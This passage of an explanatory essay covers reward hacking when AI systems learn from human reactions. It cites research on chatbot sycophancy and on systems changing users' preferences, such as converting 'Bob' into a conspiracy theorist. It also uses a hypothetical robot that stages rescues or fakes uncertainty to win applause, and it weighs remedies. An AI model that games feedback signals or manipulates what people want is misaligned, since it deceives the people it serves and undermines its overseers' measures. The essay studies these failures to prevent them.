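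Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training can produce if such users exist, not how common they are. Ratings from real users give some reason for concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that people were persecuting the user. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

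A reward model doesn't have to copy that preference. Anthropic had trained another of the tested models to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of harmful ones.

### From chatbots to robots

No one appears to have published an account of a comparable deployment in which a robot learned from the reactions of a large number of people. The same mathematics applies to robots, because it covers any behaviour with a score, but the speed and the stakes would differ.

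A robot in one station would probably learn bad habits slowly. Each version of Meta's chatbot answered a million prompts, while the delivery robot might meet a falling suitcase a few times a year. A company could speed this up by pooling data from thousands of robots or by training in simulation. But a simulated crowd's reactions would come from a model that someone built, and the robot would learn to exploit that model's errors too.

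The errors would probably be larger to begin with, because a gasp isn't clearly positive or attached to a particular action, while a heart on a message is clearly positive and attached to that message. The results could also be worse, since a staged catch can injure a child, while an unwanted goodbye wastes a few seconds.

### Changing what people want and expect

A robot could also get better reactions by lowering people's expectations, so one rewarded for delighted cheers would learn to wobble its arm before a catch. For the regular who trusts the robot, a catch is normally only 2 points better than she expected. If the wobble makes her think the robot has a 50% chance of missing, the same catch is 50 points better than she expected.

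Changing what people want raises a harder problem, because it affects the standard by which anyone would judge the robot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. He values the first one it shows him at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. After three, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gains by converting him.

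Using reactions only as evidence doesn't solve this. The system might know exactly what Bob wants at every moment and still do best by changing what he wants. Its designers have to decide which of Bob's changing preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding this, four of which are shown in the table.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may gain by making her easier to please |
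| The person as she was at the start | The system may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Every version of her, all of whom must prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing | The system may be unable to do anything |

Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Misleading headlines attract clicks to a website today but reduce readers' trust in it later, so a system that ignores the future is more likely to use them.

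Some influence is welcome, as when a teacher gets a pupil interested in chemistry. Carroll and colleagues point out that a story about good influence can have the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Suppose after a year of close passes, parents in the station no longer mind the arm. They may have learned that the robot is reliable, or they may have become careless. Their reactions would change in the same way in either case, so somebody would have to check how often the arm hits anyone to tell which had happened.

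### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to make the system cautious where its scores are uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that penalize behaviour whose estimated reward is less reliable. Suppose the robot's software predicts a score of 5 for a spectacular rescue, with an uncertainty of 3 because its training data included so few. If the robot subtracts twice the uncertainty, the score falls to −1, and it chooses a quiet rescue with a well-established score of 1 instead.

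A penalty for uncertain predictions works only if the software is uncertain about the right thing. Meta's reward model had plenty of evidence that people give hearts to goodbyes, so the penalty would probably not have prevented the goodbyes. The delivery robot needs to stay unsure whether applause means people are better off, even when it can predict the applause almost perfectly, and more recordings of applause won't settle that question.

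Judgments that users make later, after reflection, could be a better guide than their immediate reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues' data partly support this. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted on Claude's advice or words, such as by sending a message it had drafted. Users often revealed this by expressing regret. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed the mistake, and a later rating wouldn't correct for that unless they had discovered it by then.

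A later judgment is therefore more informative if the person has learned what happened. The station could show the father the robot's recording a week afterwards, including the loose strap the robot left alone. Return visits are a poorer substitute, since people may come back out of habit or because they have no other station. Han and colleagues also found such long-term signals harder to predict. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several periods, so developers can see when one improves at the expense of another.

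Developers can also limit how hard they optimize the signal. Han and colleagues found that trying different weights was a practical way to do this, and they saw no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight. In the staged-rescue example, stopping at β = 1 would have avoided the problem. But developers would need to measure the real value of some rescues to know where to stop, because the score keeps improving past that point.

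Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the unwanted behaviour, just large enough to stop training from making it more common. With β at 2, taking 1.7 points off each staged rescue would keep such rescues at 10%. But the robot would need a reliable way to detect staging, and training might make the staged rescues it misses more common. Shapira and colleagues did not test this exact correction, although they cite an experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

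Limits on training can fail if people then select for the same reactions. Suppose the station's managers try a new version of the robot's software every month and keep whichever gets the most applause. Over the years they will favour versions that stage rescues, even if training never rewarded any version for applause.
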